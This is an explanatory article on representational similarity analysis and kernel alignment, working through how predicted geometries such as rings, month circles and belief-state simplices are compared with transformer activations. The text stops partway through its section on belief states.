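# Representational similarity analysis and kernel alignment as tests of a predicted geometry in neural network activations

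## Comparing a predicted geometry with a network's activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a brain and a computer model, by checking whether items that produce similar responses in one also produce similar responses in the other. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now use RSA and the related method of centered kernel alignment (CKA) to test whether a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, have a structure that a theory predicts. For example, a theory might predict that a network that has learned the order of the months has activations for June that are closer to those for July than to those for December.

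### Activations as points

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value for a given input. The list of these values at one layer is an *activation*. An activation of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In both cases, the distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

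Language models have more than one activation per layer. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate running vector for each token position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at each layer as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

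where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update comes from a calculation on the current position alone. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) pictures two sets of highways, with the residual stream running up through the layers and attention running across the token positions. Every component reads from the stream and adds to it, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives from this that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. That makes it a natural place to measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, the vector has 4,096 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 activations.

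The distance between two activations matters because it helps limit how differently they can affect the rest of the network. Later parts of the network use an activation largely through weighted sums of its coordinates. If two activations are a distance d apart, any such sum differs between them by at most d times the length of the weight vector. Nearby activations therefore have similar effects, unless the weights are very large. But two activations can also be far apart and produce the same output, if they differ only along a direction that nothing later in the network uses.

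*Conditions* are the items an experimenter compares, such as months, cities, or positions in a game. The experimenter gives the network one or more inputs for each condition, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and usually averages them across that condition's inputs to get one point per condition.

### The problem of matching coordinates

Suppose a theory places the twelve months evenly around a circle. It describes each month with two numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions, while Llama-3.1-8B represents each month with 4,096 numbers. We don't know which of these corresponds to the horizontal position, and quite possibly none does.

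Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example of a network that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If no nonlinear step intervenes, one can convert the network so that "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" becomes (6, −2.5, 1), while its visible behaviour stays the same. None of the coordinates has a meaning after the conversion, although each had one in the original network.

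Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that measurements have found single coordinates of the residual stream to have special significance, although the theory of the architecture implies that they should not. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. But there is no particular reason for a coordinate that stands out because of Adam to line up with one axis of a calendar.

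One could instead fit a linear map from the network's coordinates to the theory's. But with twelve months and 4,096 coordinates, such a map can almost always reproduce any twelve target values exactly, even nonsense ones, so a good fit on those months is no evidence for the theory. The map needs to be tested on further data. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, raise the same problem for brain recordings and describe a way around it, which they call the "representational dissimilarity trick".

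To compare a predicted geometry with a network's activations, one can describe each only by how its conditions relate to one another. A *dissimilarity matrix* is a square table with a row and a column for every condition, and each cell holds a number that is larger when the two conditions are less alike. The table is usually symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so n conditions give n(n−1)/2 distinct numbers, or 66 for the months. The theory yields a *predicted matrix* and the activations yield a *measured matrix*. Both have months rather than the network's units as their rows and columns, so one can compare them cell by cell. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes tables of this kind as a common way to avoid aligning two sets of coordinates.

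### From brain scans to formal models

In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to connect measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models, three branches of neuroscience that had little quantitative contact. A functional MRI scan records activity in small blocks of tissue (voxels), an electrode records single cells, and a model has units, and there is no obvious way to pair them. They therefore proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix for each system and comparing the matrices. They demonstrated the method on MRI responses to pictures of objects, recorded in the early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, which they compared with models ranging from simple to complex.

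*Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) traces the idea behind representational similarity analysis to mathematical psychology, including work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970. It also notes that Laakso and Cottrell compared artificial networks in 2000 by correlating the dissimilarities among their activations. The 2008 proposal turned this into a general framework, with statistical tests, that covers brains, behaviour and models.

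Kriegeskorte also explains why a neuron-by-neuron comparison would fail even between two animals of the same species. He expects each brain to be as individual as a fingerprint at that scale, even though corresponding regions serve the same function. Dissimilarity matrices can capture what the brains have in common. For the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the visual system, the matrix from human MRI scans correlated with the matrix from single-cell recordings in monkeys, while several computational models accounted for the region poorly.

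He adds that the theory under test only has to predict which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down, and does not have to compute anything. For example, a theory that the brain sorts objects into categories predicts low dissimilarity within each category and high dissimilarity between categories. RSA can therefore compare a network with a formal model, which has no activations, as well as compare two working systems.

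### A case with four states

For example, two theories might differ on how four states, numbered 1 to 4, connect. In one, the states form a line, 1–2–3–4, and in the other they form a ring, which adds a link between 4 and 1. Under each theory, the predicted dissimilarity between two states is the smallest number of steps between them. A network with two units might have the activations (0, 0), (3, 6), (9, 6) and (12, 0) for states 1 to 4.

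| Pair | Line | Ring | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 2 | 10.8 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 2 | 10.8 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |

The line and the ring predict different distances for only one pair, states 1 and 4. In the activations, these two states are the farthest apart, which favours the line. The fit is imperfect because the points form an arch, whose ends are a little less than twice as far apart as neighbouring states, while the line predicts three times as far. Across the six pairs, the measured distances correlate at 0.95 with the line's predictions and 0.58 with the ring's. An experiment without state 4 could not have distinguished the theories, since both predict distances of 1, 2 and 1 for the remaining pairs.

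A probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from activations, would have been less informative here. A linear probe could separate states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4 in this arch, but it could do so equally well if the states lay on a straight line or at the corners of a square. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) write in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that a linear decoder reveals a single projection of the geometry.

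A second network has three units and the activations (−2, −5, −4), (−4, −1, 1), (0, 3, 3) and (6, 3, 0). These coordinates look nothing like the first network's, but all six distances are the same because the points are the original arch after a rotation and a shift. *NeuroLens* (2026) relies on this invariance to rotation to compare brain recordings from different days without a shared set of coordinates.

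Stretching the activation space, however, can change the distances between concepts. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's example, the three concepts all start out 1.4 apart. After the change of coordinates, the distances are 10.2, 5.6 and 10.9, but the network behaves as before. Two networks can therefore do the same thing with different geometries, so a poor match does not prove that a network lacks the predicted structure. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, RSA reliably tracks what the networks compute only when some constraint forces a unique similarity matrix on them.

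### Distances and inner products

Some methods start from similarities instead of distances. The *inner product* of two activations, written k(i,j) for conditions i and j, is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The table of inner products for all pairs is the *Gram matrix*, or kernel matrix. Its diagonal entry k(i,i) is the squared length of activation i. Multiplying out the squared difference between two activations gives the link between the two tables:

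d²(i,j) = k(i,i) + k(j,j) − 2k(i,j)

For states 2 and 3 of the two-unit network, k(2,2) = 45, k(3,3) = 117 and k(2,3) = 63, so d² = 45 + 117 − 126 = 36 and the distance is 6. In the three-unit network, the corresponding inner products are 18, 18 and 0, so d² is again 36. The Gram matrices differ because inner products, unlike distances, depend on where the origin lies.

Going from distances back to inner products therefore requires a choice of origin. The usual choice is the average of all the activations, and subtracting that average from each of them is called centring. The centred inner products follow from the squared distances alone:

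k(i,j) = −½ [d²(i,j) − mean of row i − mean of row j + mean of the whole table]

For states 2 and 3, the row means are both 49.5 and the overall mean is 63, so k(2,3) = −½ (36 − 49.5 − 49.5 + 63) = 0. This matches the three-unit network's value because its activations already average to zero. After centring, the two tables hold the same information. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) uses this relation to show that adding a centring step to one common form of RSA makes it identical to CKA.

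*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the same identity to prove that an RSA score depends only on the Gram matrices of the two systems. These matrices contain no information about how the rest of the network uses the activations, so the score cannot reflect it.

### Four separate questions

The claim that a network "represents the states as a ring" conflates four questions: what the theory predicts, what the experimenter measured, how well the two match, and what conclusions a match supports.

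Predicting distances from a ring of four states requires choosing how to measure them. One option is to count steps around the ring, but no four points in Euclidean space have those counts as their distances. States 2 and 4 would each have to lie exactly midway between states 1 and 3, which would put them in the same place even though they should be two steps apart. Four activations evenly spaced around a circle form a square, whose diagonals are about 1.4 times as long as its sides, while the step counts require them to be twice as long.

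The measured geometry depends on the layer. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned everyday words to places on a ring that had nothing to do with their meanings, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long series of pairs of neighbouring words. They averaged each word's residual-stream activations over a window of 50 tokens. Around layer 26 the averages formed the ring, with "apple" and "orange" almost opposite each other, as in their assigned places. At layer 6 the two words were still close together, so measuring only that layer could have led to a different conclusion.

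In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) measured the degree of match with the same kind of correlation as in the four-state case, using lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. In the four open-weight models they tested, the match generally improved as the models received more text. Such a correlation means little unless it is compared with the scores of rival theories and with an estimate of what chance alone would produce. In the four-state case, the ring scored 0.58 against the arch even though it was wrong about the only pair on which it and the line disagree, because the two make the same predictions for the other five pairs.

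The last question, whether the model uses the geometry, is the hardest. Park and colleagues think the new geometry allows the model to predict valid next words. In a preliminary test, altering activations along the main directions of the pattern affected those predictions. Lepori and colleagues are more doubtful and call the representations largely inert. Their models predicted well when they continued a sequence directly, but struggled when a few formatting tokens separated the sequence from the answer, even though the geometry was just as good.

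*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes that the geometry is a by-product of how some attention heads copy information about the preceding token into the current position. In Park and colleagues' grid experiment, the text was a random walk across the grid, so the preceding word was always a neighbour of the current one. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each one the average of its grid neighbours was enough to produce a visible grid.

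In the four-state ring, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 all lie 1.4 apart, so they have no ring structure. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours on the ring changes the distances to 1, 1.4, 1, 1, 1.4, 1. The vectors now form a square, and their distances have a correlation of exactly 1 with the ring's predictions, even though no later step has used the ring.

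## Turning a formal model into a predicted dissimilarity matrix

A formal model of a domain rarely includes a table of dissimilarities. A calendar fixes the order of the months and a grammar fixes which words depend on which, but neither fixes how far June is from September, or a verb from its object. The researcher has to add a distance, and the result of the test depends partly on that choice. The derivation takes five steps:

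1. List the states that the model distinguishes, such as months or positions in a game.
2. Choose a distance d(s,t) between every two states.
3. Assign each input that the network will receive to one of the states.
4. Fill in the matrix. The cell for two conditions holds the distance between their states.
5. Decide what counts as a prediction: only the order of the distances, or also their sizes.

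Assigning inputs to states is easy when the state is written in the input. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and converted each date to a number between 0 and 1. The names and actions varied at random and were not part of the prediction, so two sentences with the same date have a predicted distance of zero.

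Other assignments need more judgement. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) places words for water on a temperature scale. Its values for icy water (1 °C) and steam (105 °C) are uncontroversial, but it also puts hail and snow at −5 °C, and dew, fog and rain at 10 °C. If a network's activations don't match a matrix built from these temperatures, the chosen temperatures may be the reason.

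The last step matters because activations have no natural unit. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) point out that models therefore predict the ranks or the ratios of dissimilarities, not their values. Suppose a model gives three pairs the distances 1, 2 and 3. Measured distances of 1, 10 and 11 have the right order. Distances of 5, 6 and 7 also have the right spacing, and distances of 4, 8 and 12 also have the right ratios.

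### Where the distances come from

The simplest distances count *shared attributes*. If each state has attributes a₁, a₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

d(i,j) = sum of wₖ over all attributes k on which i and j differ

With one attribute and a weight of 1, this gives a matrix of zeros and ones. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) builds such a matrix from parts of speech, with 0 for two nouns and 1 for a noun and a verb. It also builds a graded matrix that adds Wiktionary tags, such as "transitive" or "informal". Two words are 0 apart if they share both a part of speech and a tag, 0.25 if they share only the part of speech, and 0.5 if they share only a tag. These values reflect an intuition about which overlaps matter more and are not derived from a grammar.

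For a model that consists of states and links, the usual choice is the *shortest path*, the step count from the four-state case. On a 4×4 grid like the one that Park and colleagues used, this is

d(i,j) = |row of i − row of j| + |column of i − column of j|

Opposite corners of the grid are 6 steps apart, or 4.2 in a straight line. Park and colleagues avoided choosing between these two distances by tracking the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of squared distances between the activations of linked states only. A low energy means that neighbours are close, however far apart the other pairs are. But the energy is also zero if all the activations are identical, so they checked that it never reached zero.

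In a *tree*, the shortest path between two nodes runs through their deepest common ancestor c, which gives

d(i,j) = depth(i) + depth(j) − 2 × depth(c)

If the states are *positions on a scale*, one can subtract them directly, d = |xᵢ − xⱼ|, or take logarithms first, d = |log xᵢ − log xⱼ|. On the logarithmic scale, one day is as far from a week as a week is from seven weeks. On a *circle* whose full turn has length 1, let δ = |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The distance along the circle is min(δ, 1 − δ), and the straight-line distance, or chord, on a circle of radius 1 is

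d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

Two states can also count as alike if they have the same *predicted future*. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model assigns to what comes next from each state. The Hellinger distance between them is

d(p,q) = √(½ × sum over outcomes k of (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

This measure is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no outcome in common. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, apply it to the output probabilities of a language model. It works equally well for probabilities from a theory, including belief states, which are distributions over the hidden states of a process. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a related proposal to derive the distance between activations from the divergence between the output distributions they lead to.

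*Decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, have two distances of their own. The successor representation of a state lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there, with later visits counting for less. If P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and γ is a discount factor below 1, these lists are the rows of

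M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, and the distance between two states is the Euclidean distance between their rows. This distance ignores rewards. A bisimulation metric includes them:

d(s,t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ W(s,t,a) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, and W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the next-state distribution of s into that of t. W uses d as its measure of distance, so d appears on both sides of the equation. Starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the solution.

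### One ring, several matrices

The choice can matter a lot on the ring of four states, 1–2–3–4–1. Suppose an agent moves to each neighbour with probability ½ and receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in the others.

| Pairs | Steps | Chord | Successor (γ = 0.9) | Next move (Hellinger) | Bisimulation (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 1–4 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2–3 and 3–4 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.5 |
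| 1–3 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Step counts, chords and successor distances all place neighbours closer together than opposite states. The distance between opposite states is 2 times the distance between neighbours for steps, 1.41 times for chords and 1.25 times for the successor representation. A correlation coefficient is unaffected by this ratio when there are only two distinct values, so with four states all three matrices would score the same.

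The Hellinger distance reverses the order. From state 1 and from state 3, the agent moves to state 2 or state 4 with equal probability, so the distance between states 1 and 3 is zero. If a network placed them together, its distances would correlate at −1 with the step counts, even though this geometry follows from the ring. The bisimulation metric, which also depends on the reward, correlates at −0.43 with the step counts.

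A poor score therefore counts only against the combination of a model and a particular distance. The task the network performs on the states can be a reason to prefer one distance to another. Tiblias and colleagues found that dates formed a circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the prompt then asked who was the first to do something. When it asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters, as would be predicted by a matrix with 0 for two dates in the same season and 1 for two dates in different seasons.

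### When points can have the predicted distances

Distances between activations are usually straight-line distances, which cannot reproduce every dissimilarity matrix. As the previous section noted, they cannot reproduce the step counts on the four-state ring. Points 1 and 3 are 2 apart, and points 2 and 4 are each 1 away from both, so points 2 and 4 would both have to be the midpoint between 1 and 3. They would then be 0 apart, but their step count is 2.

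There is a general test for larger tables. Let D² be the table of squared distances (each entry squared separately), and let J be the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Then

B = −½ J D² J

is the formula from the previous section for turning distances into centred inner products, written for the whole table at once. Points with the distances in D exist exactly when B has no negative eigenvalues, an eigenvalue being a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Bv = λv. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, give this result in a slightly different notation, in which D already holds the squares.

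If the points exist, B is their Gram matrix, so for any vector v, vᵀBv is the squared length of a weighted sum of the points and cannot be negative. B therefore has no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, if B has no negative eigenvalues, one can take perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each scaled eigenvector then gives one coordinate of every point, and the number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions the points need.

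For the ring's step counts, the first row of B is 0.75, 0.25, −1.25, 0.25, and the other rows are cyclic shifts of it. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 has eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1), so the combination point 1 − point 2 + point 3 − point 4 would need a squared length of −4.

Classical multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from distances, handles such cases by dropping the negative eigenvalues (*Visualizing Shape Functionals via Sinkhorn Multidimensional Scaling*, 2024). Dokmanić and colleagues used it to draw a good map of five Swiss cities from the train times between them, which are not exact distances. For the four-state ring, it places the states at the corners of a square on a circle of radius 1, and the distances between them are those in the chord column above.

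No other arrangement of four points has lower *distortion* than the square. The textbook chapter *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces* defines distortion as the factor by which an arrangement changes the ratios of distances. For any four points, the squares of the four sides add up to at least as much as the squares of the two diagonals. If the diagonals are at least 2 and no side is longer than D, then 4D² ≥ 8, so D is at least √2, which is the side length of a square with diagonals of 2.

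The distances in a branching tree also cannot be reproduced exactly by points in Euclidean space. In a tree with a root and three children, the root would have to be the midpoint between every two children, which would make two of the children coincide. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, prove that points can always realise the square roots of a tree's distances, which keep the same order as the distances themselves. The construction puts the root at the origin and assigns each link a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. Two nodes m links apart then differ by m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras they lie √m apart.

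Hewitt and Manning studied BERT, a transformer from Google. They found that after a learned linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' activations was roughly proportional to their distance in the sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The tree gives all links the same length, but Coenen and colleagues, in explaining this finding, measured average squared lengths from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

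### From distances in the model to distances between activations

Even a realisable matrix predicts nothing about a network unless we assume that activations are close together when the model's states are. Shepard and Chipman argued in 1970 that a mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this correspondence a second-order isomorphism.

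Cowley and colleagues tested whether concepts in two regions of the same network share an arrangement. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, they compared the differences between water words, such as from "icy water" to "boiling water", with the matching differences between Celsius temperatures, such as from 1 °C to 100 °C. Matching differences pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, but the two sets were arranged similarly. The similarities among the water differences had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those among the temperature differences, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the words.

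However, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stresses that cosine similarities, like distances, generally change under a linear change of coordinates that preserves the encoded information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared several vectors for the same sentence from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The vectors were all close together but gave very different results on language tasks, so their closeness was a poor guide to the information they shared.

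In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make the linking assumption more precise. They define a feature, such as colour or date, as a set of values with a distance between them. Their *continuous correspondence hypothesis* holds that a continuous, one-to-one map φ takes each value to a direction (a unit vector) in activation space. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the activations must then have the same topology as the feature. For example, the days of the year must form a closed loop, and the years of a century must form a curve with two ends.

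The hypothesis allows any amount of stretching and bending, so it fixes no distances. Modell and colleagues add a second hypothesis, that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity depends only on their distance:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z,z′)²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a small d, it is therefore about −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, and the distance itself is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. If one divides a path through the feature's values into many small steps and adds them up, the approximation errors vanish in the limit, which gives

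length of the path through the activations = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path through the feature

Distances *along* the curve of activations should therefore be proportional to distances in the model, even if straight-line distances are not. For example, four points spaced evenly around a closed loop match the ring's step counts when distance is measured along the loop, although no arrangement of four points has those step counts as straight-line distances.

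Modell and colleagues checked this on three features. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, processed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components of which only a few are active at a time. The years lay along the curve in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but their spacing was wrong, with recent years farther apart than early ones. When the researchers measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between the predicted distances and the distances along the curve was 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Days of the year fitted a circle with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted a colour wheel less well.

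This evidence is encouraging but limited. Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithmic scale after the linear one had failed on the same data, so the new scale needs a test on other data. The embeddings of dates and colours came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and they fitted the predicted geometry only after projection onto a few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded components often had clear structure too.

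Wurgaft and colleagues later found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted one curve through the activations for the twelve months and another through the model's output probabilities for them. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.89, while straight-line distances between the activations correlated with distances along the output curve at only 0.53. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Some of this agreement is expected, because both curves pass through the same concepts in sequence and distances along each grow with the number of concepts in between.

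### The twelve months as a circle

For the months, the states are January to December, numbered 0 to 11, and every input about June belongs to state 5. Let k be the number of months between two states by the shorter way round, so that December and January have k = 1. The model places the months evenly on a circle of radius 1, and the predicted distance is the chord

d = 2 sin(πk/12)

The row for January, starting with its distance from itself, is 0, 0.52, 1.00, 1.41, 1.73, 1.93, 2.00, 1.93, 1.73, 1.41, 1.00, 0.52. Every other row contains the same numbers, shifted. The model predicts the sizes of the distances up to a common scale factor, because the calendar doesn't determine the circle's radius.

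Twelve months on a circle of length 1 must be placed at 0/12, 1/12 and so on up to 11/12. If they were spread from 0 to 1 inclusive, January and December would fall on the same point and have a predicted distance of zero. Tiblias and colleagues spread the days of the year this way, with 1 January at 0 and 31 December at 1, but the overlap hardly matters with 365 days.

The chord matrix passes the test for realisability. Its B has entries cos(2π(i − j)/12), with two eigenvalues of 6 and ten of zero, so points with these distances exist and need two dimensions. The matrix of step counts k fails because five of the twelve eigenvalues of its B are negative, the largest in magnitude being −12. The two matrices still correlate at 0.97 over the 66 pairs. A matrix that places the months on a line, with December eleven steps from January, correlates with the chord matrix at only 0.55.

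A third matrix comes from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each one is, depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that when this holds, word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences, arrange the months in a loop. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

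The loop's first two principal components trace a circle once a year, and further pairs of components go round twice a year, three times a year and so on, with decreasing amplitude. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with separation in time, at a rate set by a free parameter σ. The table below uses σ = 1, where half a year has length 1, and rescales all three matrices so that opposite months are 2 apart.

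| Months apart | Pairs | Chord | Steps | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three matrices put the pairs of months in the same order of distance, so a test that uses only that order cannot distinguish them. The relative distances differ most for neighbouring months, which are 17% as far apart as opposite months by step counts, 26% by chords and 57% by co-occurrence.

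## Belief states in transformers: a prediction derived and tested

When a known random process generates a network's training text, one can derive what the best possible predictor must track. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this to predict a geometry and looked for it in small transformers.

### What an ideal observer believes

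A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) moves between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token with each move. Only the tokens are visible. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

One of Shai and colleagues' examples is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, named after the token that comes next. The rows of T(0) are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (½, 0, 0), and the rows of T(1) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, 0, 0).

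An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens cannot always tell which state the process is in. The *belief state* η is the list of probabilities that such an observer should assign to the states. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The product ηT(x) lists, for each state, the probability of seeing x and ending up in that state. Its sum, ηT(x)1, is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

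Before any token arrives, the belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is 0, then ηT(0) = (1/6, 1/3, 0), which sums to 1/2, so the new belief is (⅓, ⅔, 0). If the second token is also 0, the product is (0, ⅓, 0) and the belief becomes (0, 1, 0). The observer is now certain, because two zeros in a row can only be a random 0 followed by the fixed one. The process has seven belief states in all:

| Tokens so far | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
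|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ |

The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. With n hidden states, the triangle becomes a *simplex* of n − 1 dimensions. The predicted dissimilarity between two inputs is the straight-line distance between their points.

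This prediction differs from one based on next-token probabilities alone. The beliefs after no tokens, after 10 and after 01 all give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but the distances between them are 0.41, 0.82 and 1.22. Across all 21 pairs of belief states, the distances between beliefs correlate at only 0.50 with the differences in next-token probability.

A good predictor needs these extra distinctions later. If a 0 follows 01, that 0 was the random bit, and the next token must be 0. If a 0 follows 10, the next token must be 1. A recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token, cannot predict optimally if it merges the two cases. This argument does not strictly apply to a transformer, because it can look back at the earlier tokens at every position. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the geometry in transformers as a hypothesis that needs experimental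 confirmation.

### The Mess3 fractal

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

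An initial A changes the belief from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the first probability to 0.97, while a B in its place would change the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer never becomes certain, so longer inputs keep producing new beliefs. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle inside it, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs form a fractal, and this shape is a useful prediction because a network would be unlikely to produce it by accident.

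Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They then took the activation a at the final layer for each possible input, paired it with the correct belief b, and fitted a linear regression

b ≈ Wa + c

choosing the matrix W and the vector c to minimise the squared error. The projected activations reproduced the fractal closely.

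As the case of twelve months and 4,096 coordinates showed, a regression can produce a predicted shape from activations that don't contain it. That is less likely here because the regression has only 65 adjustable numbers for each hidden state, while three tokens in a window of ten allow 59,049 sequences. The researchers also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer matched their inputs, and the regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar to that from fitting all of them. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so it was not simply a product of the architecture.

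In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The error of the belief regression kept falling smoothly as the networks' predictions improved. In a single run ten times longer still, the error stopped falling, rose, and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a geometry close to the predicted one, since a transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs.

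One important weakness of Mess3 as a test is that a network that represented only its next-token predictions would contain the same fractal. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in the first state, and the same holds for the other tokens and their states. Distances between next-token predictions are therefore 0.66 times the distances between beliefs.

### Beliefs against next-token predictions

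Shai and colleagues used the Random-Random-XOR process to separate the two predictions. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, then starts again. It has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two after it (one for each value), and two after the second bit (one for each XOR). In the first three, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A geometry based on next-token predictions therefore places these three states at the same point, while one based on beliefs places them 1.41 apart.

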